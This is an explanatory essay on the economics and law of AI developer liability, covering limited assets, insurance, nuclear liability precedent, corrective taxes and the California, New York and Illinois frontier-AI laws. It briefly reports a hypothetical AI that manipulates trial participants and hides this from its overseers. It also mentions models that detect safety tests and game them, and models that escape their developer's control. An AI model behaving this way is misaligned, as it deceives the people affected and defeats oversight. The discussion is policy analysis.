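Two proposals in Congress would set national rules. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let people sue AI developers under a federal claim modelled on products liability. If judges read it as they have read some state law, bystanders could face the fertiliser problem again. The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would require developers to "prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users", and the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, would enforce this duty. That wording may not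 cover a victim like Adams, who was killed by her son, the user.

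## What if the harm exceeds everything the developer owns?

An outsider who wins in court can collect only what the developer has. The drone contractor in the earlier example could pay for only a fifth of the damage it might do, so it ignored the rest when deciding how much to spend on safety. A developer is much richer than a small contractor, but its model could also do much more damage.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed how this limit affects people's choices. Someone who owns $30,000 would lose everything to a judgment of either $30,000 or $100,000, so the larger judgment is no more of a deterrent. In general, an injurer with assets *A* who might do harm *D* considers only the smaller of *A* and *D*.

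Suppose a developer owns $100 billion, and its new model has a 1 per cent chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. A $2 billion safeguard would cut the chance to 0.5 per cent. On average, that would save society 0.5 per cent of $1 trillion, or $5 billion, so the safeguard is well worth buying. But the developer can lose at most $100 billion. The safeguard would save it only 0.5 per cent of that, or $0.5 billion, so the developer does not buy it.

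This calculation assumes strict liability. Shavell found that negligence law gives injurers with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful, because someone who takes proper care owes nothing at all. If a court would consider it careless to leave out the safeguard, adding it removes the developer's whole expected liability instead of half:

| What the developer owns | What the safeguard saves it under strict liability | What the safeguard saves it under negligence |
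|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |
| $300 billion | $1.5 billion | $3 billion |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $10 billion |

Under strict liability, the developer therefore buys the safeguard once it owns $400 billion, compared with $200 billion under negligence. Negligence loses this advantage if the court cannot tell that the safeguard was a reasonable precaution.

Limited assets also affect whether a developer releases the model. Suppose the release is worth $3 billion, all of which goes to the developer. Even with the safeguard, the release costs society an average of $7 billion ($2 billion for the safeguard and $5 billion in remaining harm), so the developer should hold the model back. But without the safeguard, the developer expects to pay only $1 billion in damages, so it releases the model and expects to come out $2 billion ahead.

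### How large a disaster could a developer pay for?

Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage in 2005, and the Covid pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate. Friedman (2025), citing both disasters in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that no AI company could pay for harm on this scale by itself. That now looks too pessimistic for a disaster like Katrina, at least for the richest companies. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion, 14 times Katrina's damage, at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. But another Covid would cost about nine times Anthropic's value that day.

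A company can't pay victims with its market value, however. That value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, and it mostly reflects the profits investors expect in future. To pay damages, the company needs cash. Once its own cash ran out, it would have to borrow, sell assets or issue new shares, and a disaster would make all of these harder. Customers might leave, a government might shut the model down, and new investors would know that their money was going to victims. Existing shareholders would not normally have to pay the rest, because the law limits their loss to what they paid for their shares.

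Much of what a young AI company owns is hard to sell. Cristian Trout points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that start-ups' main assets are their algorithms, their brand and their employees' knowledge. Employees can leave, and California does not enforce contracts that stop them from joining a rival.

Market value matters more for deterrence. If a disaster bankrupted Anthropic, its shareholders could lose its entire market value of $1.75 trillion, even if the victims received only a small part of it. A developer with that much to lose would willingly pay $2 billion to halve a 1 per cent risk of such a disaster. Trout sees the omission of future profits as one of the main weaknesses of Shavell's model. But a developer will expect to lose less if it thinks it can avoid blame, settle cheaply or get a government rescue.

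In December 2025, Trout asked which developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, but that many start-ups might go bankrupt. He thought Anthropic might be an exception because it seemed the start-up most likely to be able to raise more money. Anthropic is now worth far more than its valuation of about $60 billion then, so that part of his analysis is out of date.

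He concluded that the leading developers take too little care more because of the race for market share and founders' overconfidence than because they lack assets. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. His argument is convincing for a loss of $20 billion, but a loss of several trillion dollars would exceed what any of these companies could pay.

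Harm would exceed a smaller developer's assets much sooner. By Trout's figures, Cohere had annual revenue of about $100 million in 2025 and Mistral about $30 million. A developer that gives away its model's weights may earn nothing from most of the people who run the model, so its assets need not grow with the harm the model can do. People could also keep using downloaded copies after the developer went bankrupt. If the developer is abroad, as Moonshot AI is, an American court may struggle to collect even the assets the developer has.

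### Harm that no court can repay

If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue, judge the case or receive the money. A developer can therefore expect to pay no damages for human extinction, however rich it is and whatever the law says.

Lesser catastrophes could come close to this. An attack that disabled power and banking for months might also stop the courts from working. A pandemic that killed 10 million people would do $10 trillion of harm even at the low value of $1 million per life used earlier. The courts might survive it, but they could collect only a fraction of that sum.

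Liability may still reduce these risks indirectly. If large and small disasters have some of the same causes, a developer that tries to prevent the ones it can pay for will also make the others less likely. Trout's case for insurance and Weil's proposal to change what courts award both rely on this overlap.

### Charging for the catastrophe in advance

Weil wants courts to collect some of the missing money before a catastrophe happens, through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. Courts would award them when an AI system caused harm that its developer could pay for, but that could easily have been a disaster nobody could pay for.

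Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a drug with a risk of extreme side effects. When the system cannot recruit enough people honestly, it manipulates people into taking part instead of telling its human overseers. The direct harm might be small enough to compensate, but a system that deceives people to finish a task could do much worse if it had more power.

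In the earlier example, the developer can pay only $100 billion, which leaves $900 billion of the harm unpaid. Because the harm has a 1 per cent chance of happening, the expected unpaid harm is $9 billion. Suppose the model also has a 30 per cent chance of first causing a smaller incident of the same kind. If the court adds $30 billion to the damages for that incident, the developer's expected payment rises by 30 per cent of $30 billion, or $9 billion, which equals the expected unpaid harm.

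Now suppose the safeguard halves the chance of both the incident and the catastrophe. It saves the developer $4.5 billion in punitive damages, as well as the $0.5 billion it saved before. The total is $5 billion, exactly what the safeguard saves society, so the developer buys it.

The main objection is that a catastrophe may come without a smaller incident first, and that developers may learn to prevent the smaller incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose a cheap patch cuts the chance of an incident from 30 to 5 per cent but leaves the chance of a catastrophe unchanged. The patch saves the developer $7.5 billion in expected damages. The real safeguard would then save only another $1.25 billion, so the developer would again refuse to pay $2 billion for it. The court could raise the award to $180 billion to make up for the rarer incidents, but the developer could not pay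 more than the $100 billion it owns.

To address this danger, Weil would make the award depend heavily on whether the cheapest ways to prevent the small harm would also help prevent the large one. Developers would then gain less from superficial patches, but they would also pay little for any risk whose warning signs are easy to suppress. He accepts that his plan would do little about disasters that developers expect to come without warning.

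It would also require a large change in the law. American courts award punitive damages only for conduct that is at least reckless, and they have no precedent for basing them on a disaster that did not happen. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of that disaster. An estimate ten times too high or too low would turn the correct award of $30 billion into $300 billion or $3 billion.

Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, study a surcharge that is simpler because courts don't have to decide which accidents were near misses. Their model covers products such as self-driving cars, which can cause ordinary accidents but may also carry a small risk of harm so large that full liability is impractical. Companies choose how much the AI does without its user and how much to spend on safety research. Making them pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can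 leave society better off, even if it also reduces safety research, because it discourages them from giving the AI too much autonomy.

How well this works depends on which risks the research reduces. If it reduces the AI's risks in general, a well-designed liability rule can produce the right amount of both research and autonomy. If it reduces only the extreme risk, no liability rule can fully correct companies' incentives, presumably because the research does not lower the damages they pay for ordinary accidents. In the version published in *The Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua add that regulation limiting the extreme risk can do better than liability in this second case. Testing whether a model would help someone make a pathogen seems to be an example, since it does nothing to prevent car crashes or data leaks.

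### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman proposes that if a frontier developer, one that builds the most advanced models, cannot pay in full for a catastrophe, all the others should have to cover the rest. He calls this shared residual liability. Riskier companies would pay larger shares, based on a formula that might include their computing power, the size of their models and their revenue from AI. He modelled the idea on the state guaranty funds that pay claims when an American insurer fails.

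Suppose ten developers each own $100 billion, so together they could pay the whole $1 trillion. The safeguard is still worth only $0.5 billion to the developer whose model needs it, but it is now worth a combined $4.5 billion to the other nine, who together might have to pay $900 billion. Those nine have good reason to pay for the safeguard, share research that makes it cheaper, or press the developer to accept an outside audit. This is the kind of bargain Coase described, and nine known companies can reach it far more easily than millions of future victims can.

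It is uncertain whether rivals could control one another. Each of the nine saves only $0.5 billion, so no single company would pay for the safeguard, and each would prefer to leave the cost to the others. They would also need to know what a competitor's unreleased model could do, which the competitor wants to hide. Agreements between competitors may also break antitrust law, though Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive a legal challenge and suggests an explicit exemption.

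The companies might also lack the money when victims needed it. Paying for a $1 trillion disaster would take everything from all ten, including the careful ones. If the disaster also destroyed confidence in AI, the nine companies that didn't cause it might no longer be worth $900 billion together.

Friedman is more concerned with moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears part of the cost. If rivals pay only after the responsible developer has nothing left, that developer has as much to lose as before. He is reluctant to insist that the developer exhaust its assets first, because bankruptcy could interrupt valuable safety work or pass the company's technology to a less careful owner. But if rivals paid for everything above $20 billion, the safeguard would be worth only $0.1 billion to the responsible developer. One of his remedies is to make that developer repay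 its rivals over time.

His plan also relies on ordinary liability. If injured people can rarely prove a case against the developer that caused the harm, the other developers face little risk.

### When insurance makes developers safer

A developer that can lose only $100 billion has little reason to insure itself against $1 trillion of damages, because nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. The law would therefore probably have to require the insurance.

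The fair premium for full cover against a 1 per cent chance of $1 trillion in damages is $10 billion. If a safeguard costing $2 billion reduces the premium to $5 billion, the developer saves $3 billion overall. The premium makes the developer pay for the risk before anyone is hurt, while it still has the money.

But the insurer has to be able to see the safeguard. If it can't, it charges the same premium either way, and a fully insured developer saves nothing by being careful. Insurance would then remove even the $0.5 billion incentive the developer had without it. Shavell gives the example of an insurer that can check whether a nuclear plant has a safety device but not how well the owner trains its operators. An AI insurer could probably check that a filter was running, but would find it harder to judge how seriously staff took a worrying test result.

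*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that when insurers cannot observe how much care companies take, requiring companies to own a minimum amount of assets may be better than requiring them to buy insurance, because their own money stays at risk. But such a rule excludes some small companies whose work is worth more than the harm it is expected to do.

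Insurers' record in other industries is mixed. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company and so has an interest in the answer, gives examples of both success and failure:

- Car insurers tested how well cars protect people in crashes long before the American government's road-safety agency did, and lobbied for compulsory airbags.
- Drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30 per cent safer, according to one study.
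- Another study of car insurance and road deaths found strong evidence that people with insurance took more risks.
- Cyber insurers have hired lawyers who bury damaging information, which reduces their clients' liability but makes further harm more likely.

He also cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling as evidence that companies with little to lose take less care, and that compulsory insurance can help.

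Trout expects insurers to help most with rare, very large accidents whose victims are not customers. Customers already put some pressure on a company that sells them a faulty product, so insurers can add less when the victims are customers. An insurer that could owe billions after one accident also has to examine its clients before it has years of claims to study. He recommends making insurance compulsory only for catastrophes, and concentrating it in one specialised insurer. Ideally this would be a mutual, owned by its policyholders, because they would all gain from preventing losses. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owned.

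So far, insurers have tended to avoid the risk. In late 2025, few policies mentioned AI, though brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the small claims that had arisen, such as those over false output or copyright. But insurers were adding more AI exclusions, and Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, was about to introduce generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. Existing policies also almost always excluded war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Trout concluded that the economy was largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

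Private insurers could not cover the whole loss. The $20 billion limit is 16 per cent of the damage from Katrina and 2 per cent of $1 trillion. If the developer had that much cover on top of its own $100 billion, the safeguard would save it at most $0.6 billion, still far less than the $2 billion it costs. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) likewise estimates that losses in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers but not exceed their capacity. It describes larger disasters, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, as almost uninsurable, and warns that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse.

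### How nuclear power divides the bill

The United States has dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The act encouraged private investment by limiting how much a plant's owner could owe after an accident, and it now runs until the end of 2065. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, explains the arrangement in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*:

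| Source of money for one accident | Amount |
|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $500 million |
| Payments by the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| A possible 5 per cent surcharge on those payments | About $750 million |
| Anything more | Congress decides whether to provide relief |

The total is about $16.3 billion, and the industry owes nothing beyond that, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises Congress.

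Reactor owners already share residual liability, because a serious accident at one plant would cost the owners of all the others money. No accident has tested the scheme on that scale. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the $140 million of private insurance then available. Nuclear insurers also inspect plants and adjust premiums using an engineering rating.

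Critics call the limit an unjustified subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of a major accident, as the Congressional Research Service (2018) reports. Supporters reply that victims are more certain to be paid, and may be paid sooner, than through ordinary lawsuits. Both sides may be right, since the same rule can help victims collect while giving owners less reason to prevent the worst accidents.

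Applying the same limit to AI would weaken developers' incentives. The $16.3 billion is only 13 per cent of the damage Katrina did. Even if the responsible developer had to pay all of it, the $2 billion safeguard would save it only about $80 million, compared with $500 million when everything it owns is at risk. There are also far fewer frontier developers than reactors, so each would have to pay much more to raise the same amount.

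Trout suggests that the government could charge developers for the part of the risk that private insurers can't cover. The government would act as the insurer of last resort and base each premium on the risk, even for disasters that would leave nobody to make a claim. The premium would work as a tax on dangerous models, and the money could pay for safety research.

In the example, the government would charge the developer $9 billion for the $900 billion of harm it could not pay for, and $4.5 billion once it added the safeguard. Together with the $0.5 billion the developer already saves, this $4.5 billion reduction would be enough to make it buy the safeguard without a lawsuit or a smaller accident first. But the government would need a good estimate of the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and would need to tell whether the safeguard had halved that chance.

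## What can rules set in advance do that lawsuits cannot?

A victim can normally sue only after the harm has happened, but a government can act earlier. It can require a safeguard, tax a risk, make developers disclose what they know, or stop a release. These measures don't depend on tracing the harm afterwards or on the developer having enough money left to pay for it, but they do require officials to judge a danger that may not have caused any harm yet.

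### Four tests

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) named four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, how likely the injurer is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Developers usually know more about their models than officials do, which favours liability over rules set in advance. A developer that has to pay for harm will use what it knows to decide which safeguards are worth their cost, and officials don't need to know any of it. Frontier developers can test a model for months before anyone outside sees it. Officials may know more about some threats, such as who is trying to build a weapon. The developer's advantage is smallest for catastrophes, because it is largely guessing about those too.

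Suppose a safeguard costs 10. It prevents 50 of harm to strangers in half of all models and only 2 in the rest. Developers know which kind they have, but the regulator does not:

| Policy | Which models get the safeguard? | Average gain to society per model |
|---|---|---|
| Developers pay for all the harm | The riskier half | 20 |
| Every model must have the safeguard | All of them | 16 |
| Developers pay for a tenth of the harm | None | 0 |

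The rule wastes money on the safer models, but it is much better than weak liability. A developer might expect to pay for only a tenth of the harm it causes, either because it has too little money or because most victims will never sue, which is why Shavell's tests include both problems. The richest developers could pay for most ordinary accidents, but none could pay for a pandemic as harmful as Covid, so ability to pay is a reason to prefer regulation for the largest risks.

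Regulation also has an advantage when those responsible for harm may escape a lawsuit. Victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. Weil, who is otherwise optimistic about liability, adds that some harms, such as AI-generated misinformation before an election, are unlikely to lead to a claim. In another of his examples, a developer publishes details of its training, slower rivals catch up, and the leading companies respond by hurrying and taking less care. Nobody could reasonably sue the first developer for an accident that followed. Many governments are also immune from lawsuits, and Weil expects damages to have little effect on officials, who respond more to politics.

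Courts deal only with harm that has occurred, while a regulator has to check careful developers as well as careless ones. This makes liability cheaper for the many everyday uses of AI. But only a few companies build the most advanced models, so inspecting them would cost little compared with the harm their models could cause. Lawsuits can also be expensive, as the dozens of motions in the Tumbler Ridge cases suggest.

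The tests therefore favour liability when a drone sprays the wrong vineyard, if the neighbour can find a defendant who can pay, and they favour regulation for a pandemic. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concluded that using both is generally best, since regulators lack perfect information and injurers may escape paying. A rule can set a minimum, and the threat of damages can make developers do more when they know their model is riskier than usual. They would lose that incentive if following the rule protected them from lawsuits.

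### Taxing the expected harm

A corrective tax, an idea that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920, is a charge on an activity for the harm it is expected to do to outsiders. The government collects the tax whether or not the harm occurs, so the developer pays even if no victim could win a case.

Take the earlier safeguard that costs 10, saves the buyer 4 and saves strangers 50. Suppose the model does 60 of expected harm to strangers without it and 10 with it. The table adds up what the developer and buyer together would pay under two taxes:

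| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the safeguard | 0 | 10 |
| Buyer's own expected loss | 4 | 0 |
| Total with a tax equal to the expected harm | 64 | 20 |
| Total with a flat tax of 35 | 39 | 45 |

The tax that varies with the harm makes the safeguard well worth adding for the developer. It also adds the remaining 10 of harm to the price, so people who value the model at less than its full cost won't buy it. The flat tax raises the price too, but it gives the developer no reason to add the safeguard, because the developer owes 35 with or without it.

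If courts already made the developer pay for some of this harm, a tax on all of it would charge the developer twice for that part. The tax should cover only the harm the developer would not otherwise pay for, like the government premium for the part of a catastrophe that a bankrupt developer could not pay for.

To set the right tax rate, a government has to estimate the harm in advance. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* describes how difficult this is. Before an attack, nobody knows which criminals will use a model's hacking skills, or which of those skills they will use. Misinformation spreads too widely for anyone to trace its effects to particular outputs, and the probability of a catastrophe is speculative. Even the harm from water use, which can be metered, is hard to estimate because water is worth more in a dry region than in a wet one.

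Governments would therefore probably tax something easier to count, and each choice leaves a gap:

| What the government taxes | What the tax misses |
|---|---|
| Tokens, the pieces of text that customers pay a model to process | Training, and models that companies run for themselves |
| Purchases of data-centre computing | Developers that build their own data centres |
| Models above a certain size | Dangerous models just below the limit |
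| Revenue | Models that developers give away |
| Unusually high profits | Dangerous developers that make little profit |

A filter that blocks requests for weapons barely changes a developer's computing use or earnings. A tax on computing or earnings would therefore work much like the flat tax of 35. A computing tax could even discourage safety, because testing a model thoroughly also takes computing.

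Faivre and Cen suggest lower taxes for models that do well on public safety tests. This would match the tax more closely to the harm, but developers could train for the tests without making their models much safer. Models that can detect when they are being tested would make the problem worse.

Taxes are easier to justify for harms that grow with a measurable input. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. By contrast, Faivre and Cen doubt that governments should tax privacy violations or discrimination at all, since people might take such a tax to mean that a company may violate people's rights as long as it pays.

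Even a badly targeted tax raises money, which could pay for inspectors or help people who have lost their jobs. But unlike damages, the money doesn't go to the people harmed unless lawmakers direct it to them.

### What three American states require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both passed in late 2025, regulate the most advanced models. Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. He warned that without such rules a few companies could "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", according to Dougherty (2026), in *Illinois Governor Signs AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*.

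The laws share most of their definitions and thresholds, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, counting New York's law as later amended. The main differences appear in Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* covers enforcement:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
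|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, from 2028 |
| Who can enforce the law | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Can victims sue under it? | No | No | No |

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main duties apply to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028 these developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessments of those risks. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which a law covering only products on sale would not address.

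A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. The law therefore covers the harms that buyers have the least reason to prevent, but it leaves out most of the harms in the incident databases, such as a data leak at an online shop or a sexual image of a stranger.

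The computing threshold is also a poor measure of danger. If a developer finds a way to train an equally capable model with less computing, the model can fall outside the law.

Most of these duties reveal information but do not make developers bear the cost of the harm they cause, so someone with power over the developer still has to act on that information. Buyers may not, because a risk to strangers affects them little, but an insurer could raise the developer's premium, and legislators could tighten the rules. Victims might also use a published plan in court, since a developer that ignored its own plan would find it harder to argue that it had been careful. SB 315 leaves existing rights to sue in place, while SB 3444 would have restricted them.

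The law makes large developers share the expense of running it and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But the fines are for breaking the law's requirements and don't depend on how much harm the model does. The larger fine is only 0.15 per cent of the price of the $2 billion safeguard in the earlier example, and a developer that never promised that safeguard in its plan could leave it out without paying a fine. Fining developers for breaking their own plans may even encourage them to promise less.

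### Who chooses the auditor?

Under SB 315, the developer chooses its auditor and can pay for the audit. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. But a developer can replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

SB 315 requires none of the changes that made auditors more honest in the Gujarat experiment. Illinois could fairly easily assign the auditors itself and pay them from a central fund, because it will already be collecting fees from every large developer.

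The value of an audit also depends on what the auditor checks. An auditor in Gujarat measured pollution, but an auditor in Illinois will check whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including following its own plan. A developer could pass by carefully following a weak plan. The developer must let the auditor see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but may forbid copying or note-taking for security reasons. It must then publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days.

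Competent auditors may also be scarce at first. According to MultiState, the delay until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to develop the expertise.

### Could Congress override the states?

The Trump administration strongly opposed state laws that regulate AI developers, and several proposals in Congress would replace them with national rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They then introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and set a single national standard for reporting catastrophic risks. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent it to committee on 23 July.

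A Senate draft would go further by giving AI companies a duty of care and letting the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Blocking a model could prevent a harm too large for anyone to pay for, which damages cannot do. If the override removed third parties' negligence claims under state law and they could not sue under the new federal duty, they would have to rely on officials to protect them.

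SB 315 lets developers comply by meeting a federal standard if Illinois decides that the standard is at least as strict as its own, including on audits.

### Safety research that rivals can use

Even if developers had to pay for all the harm they cause, there would still be too little safety research. Weil describes this research as a public good because many developers can use the same idea without using it up, and it is hard to keep an idea from rivals once someone has used it.

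Suppose five developers are each fully liable for the harm their models do. A research project costs 10 and would cut each developer's expected damages by 4. The project is worth doing because it saves 20 in total, but a developer that pays for it alone loses 6, so each would rather wait for another to do it. Without liability, a selfish developer would gain nothing from the project, so liability helps, but not enough to make paying for it alone worthwhile. A corrective tax has the same weakness, because the project would cut each developer's own tax bill by only 4.

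The five companies could split the cost and pay 2 each, but a company that refused to contribute could still use the results. A developer could try to keep its findings secret, but then its rivals' models would stay as dangerous. A government grant of 7 would solve the problem in this example, since the developer would spend 3 of its own money to save 4. Weil also suggests prizes and private philanthropy. Outside funding matters most for research that reduces only the extreme risks, where Chen and Hua found that no liability rule fully corrects companies' incentives.

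Outsiders would benefit from a grant to developers without having to prove that anyone had harmed them. But officials would have to choose which projects to support, and they might pay for work that developers would have done anyway.

### Victims in other countries

A model built by a company in one country can harm people in another. The victims may be able to sue at home, but Weil points out that the judgment may be hard to enforce if the developer has few assets there. If they sue where the developer is based, the developer may argue that the case belongs in the victims' country, as OpenAI has done with the families from Tumbler Ridge. Treaties to enforce each other's judgments would help, but only when victims can identify the developer.

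Foreign victims also can't vote for the government that regulates the developer. Suppose a safety rule would cost the developer's country 10, save its own residents 4 and save foreigners 50. A government that cares only about its residents will reject the rule, just as a selfish buyer refuses to pay for the safeguard with the same figures. Foreign victims count towards Illinois's threshold of 50 victims, because the law doesn't limit where they live. But only the Illinois attorney general, who is elected by the state's voters, can enforce it.

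The victims' government can set conditions for selling a model in its market. This works best for a large market such as the European Union, since a developer might leave a small one. Such conditions do little about an attacker abroad who uses a downloaded model. A person in Japan whose data leaked in such an attack might have no one to sue and no say in the laws of the attacker's country or the developer's.

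### What regulation can get wrong

Regulators may know too little to write good rules. Faivre and Cen note that governments struggle to compete with companies for AI experts. Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that evaluates models, up to $10 million for 2026, which is 2 per cent of the yearly revenue at which Illinois treats a developer as large. Letting developers write their own safety plans, as the three states do, makes officials less likely to require something useless, but it also lets developers decide how much safety is enough.

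Companies can also shape the rules in their own favour, which economists call regulatory capture. A few rich developers stand to gain a lot from an exemption, while millions of possible victims have little reason to lobby because each would benefit only slightly. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* warns that lobbying could weaken an AI tax or shift its cost to smaller firms, and cites evidence that companies tend to pay lower tax rates if they lobby. Supporters of audits had wanted them in the California and New York laws too, but neither law included them. Capture is a reason to keep liability alongside regulation, although companies can also lobby to weaken liability, as OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill SB 3444 showed.

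A rule that prevents harm to some outsiders can take benefits away from others. Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability also applies to a tax on harm, which could stop a release that does strangers more good than harm. An official with the power to block models might also stop such a release, because the public can see an accident more easily than a cure that arrives two years late. The objection is strongest against broad taxes on computing or use, and much weaker against a rule that blocks help with making a pathogen, since few people would lose anything useful.

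Finally, a tax on training or data centres gives companies a reason to train their models in another state or country. The place they leave could lose jobs while the danger stays the same. Strict liability can have the same effect. Taxes or rules on use are harder to escape, because a developer that moves abroad still has to comply wherever it sells. SB 315 applies to large developers that build, release or run a frontier model even partly in Illinois. Dougherty reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market. Few companies would give up that much of the market to avoid an audit, but a developer abroad that gives its model away has much less to lose.
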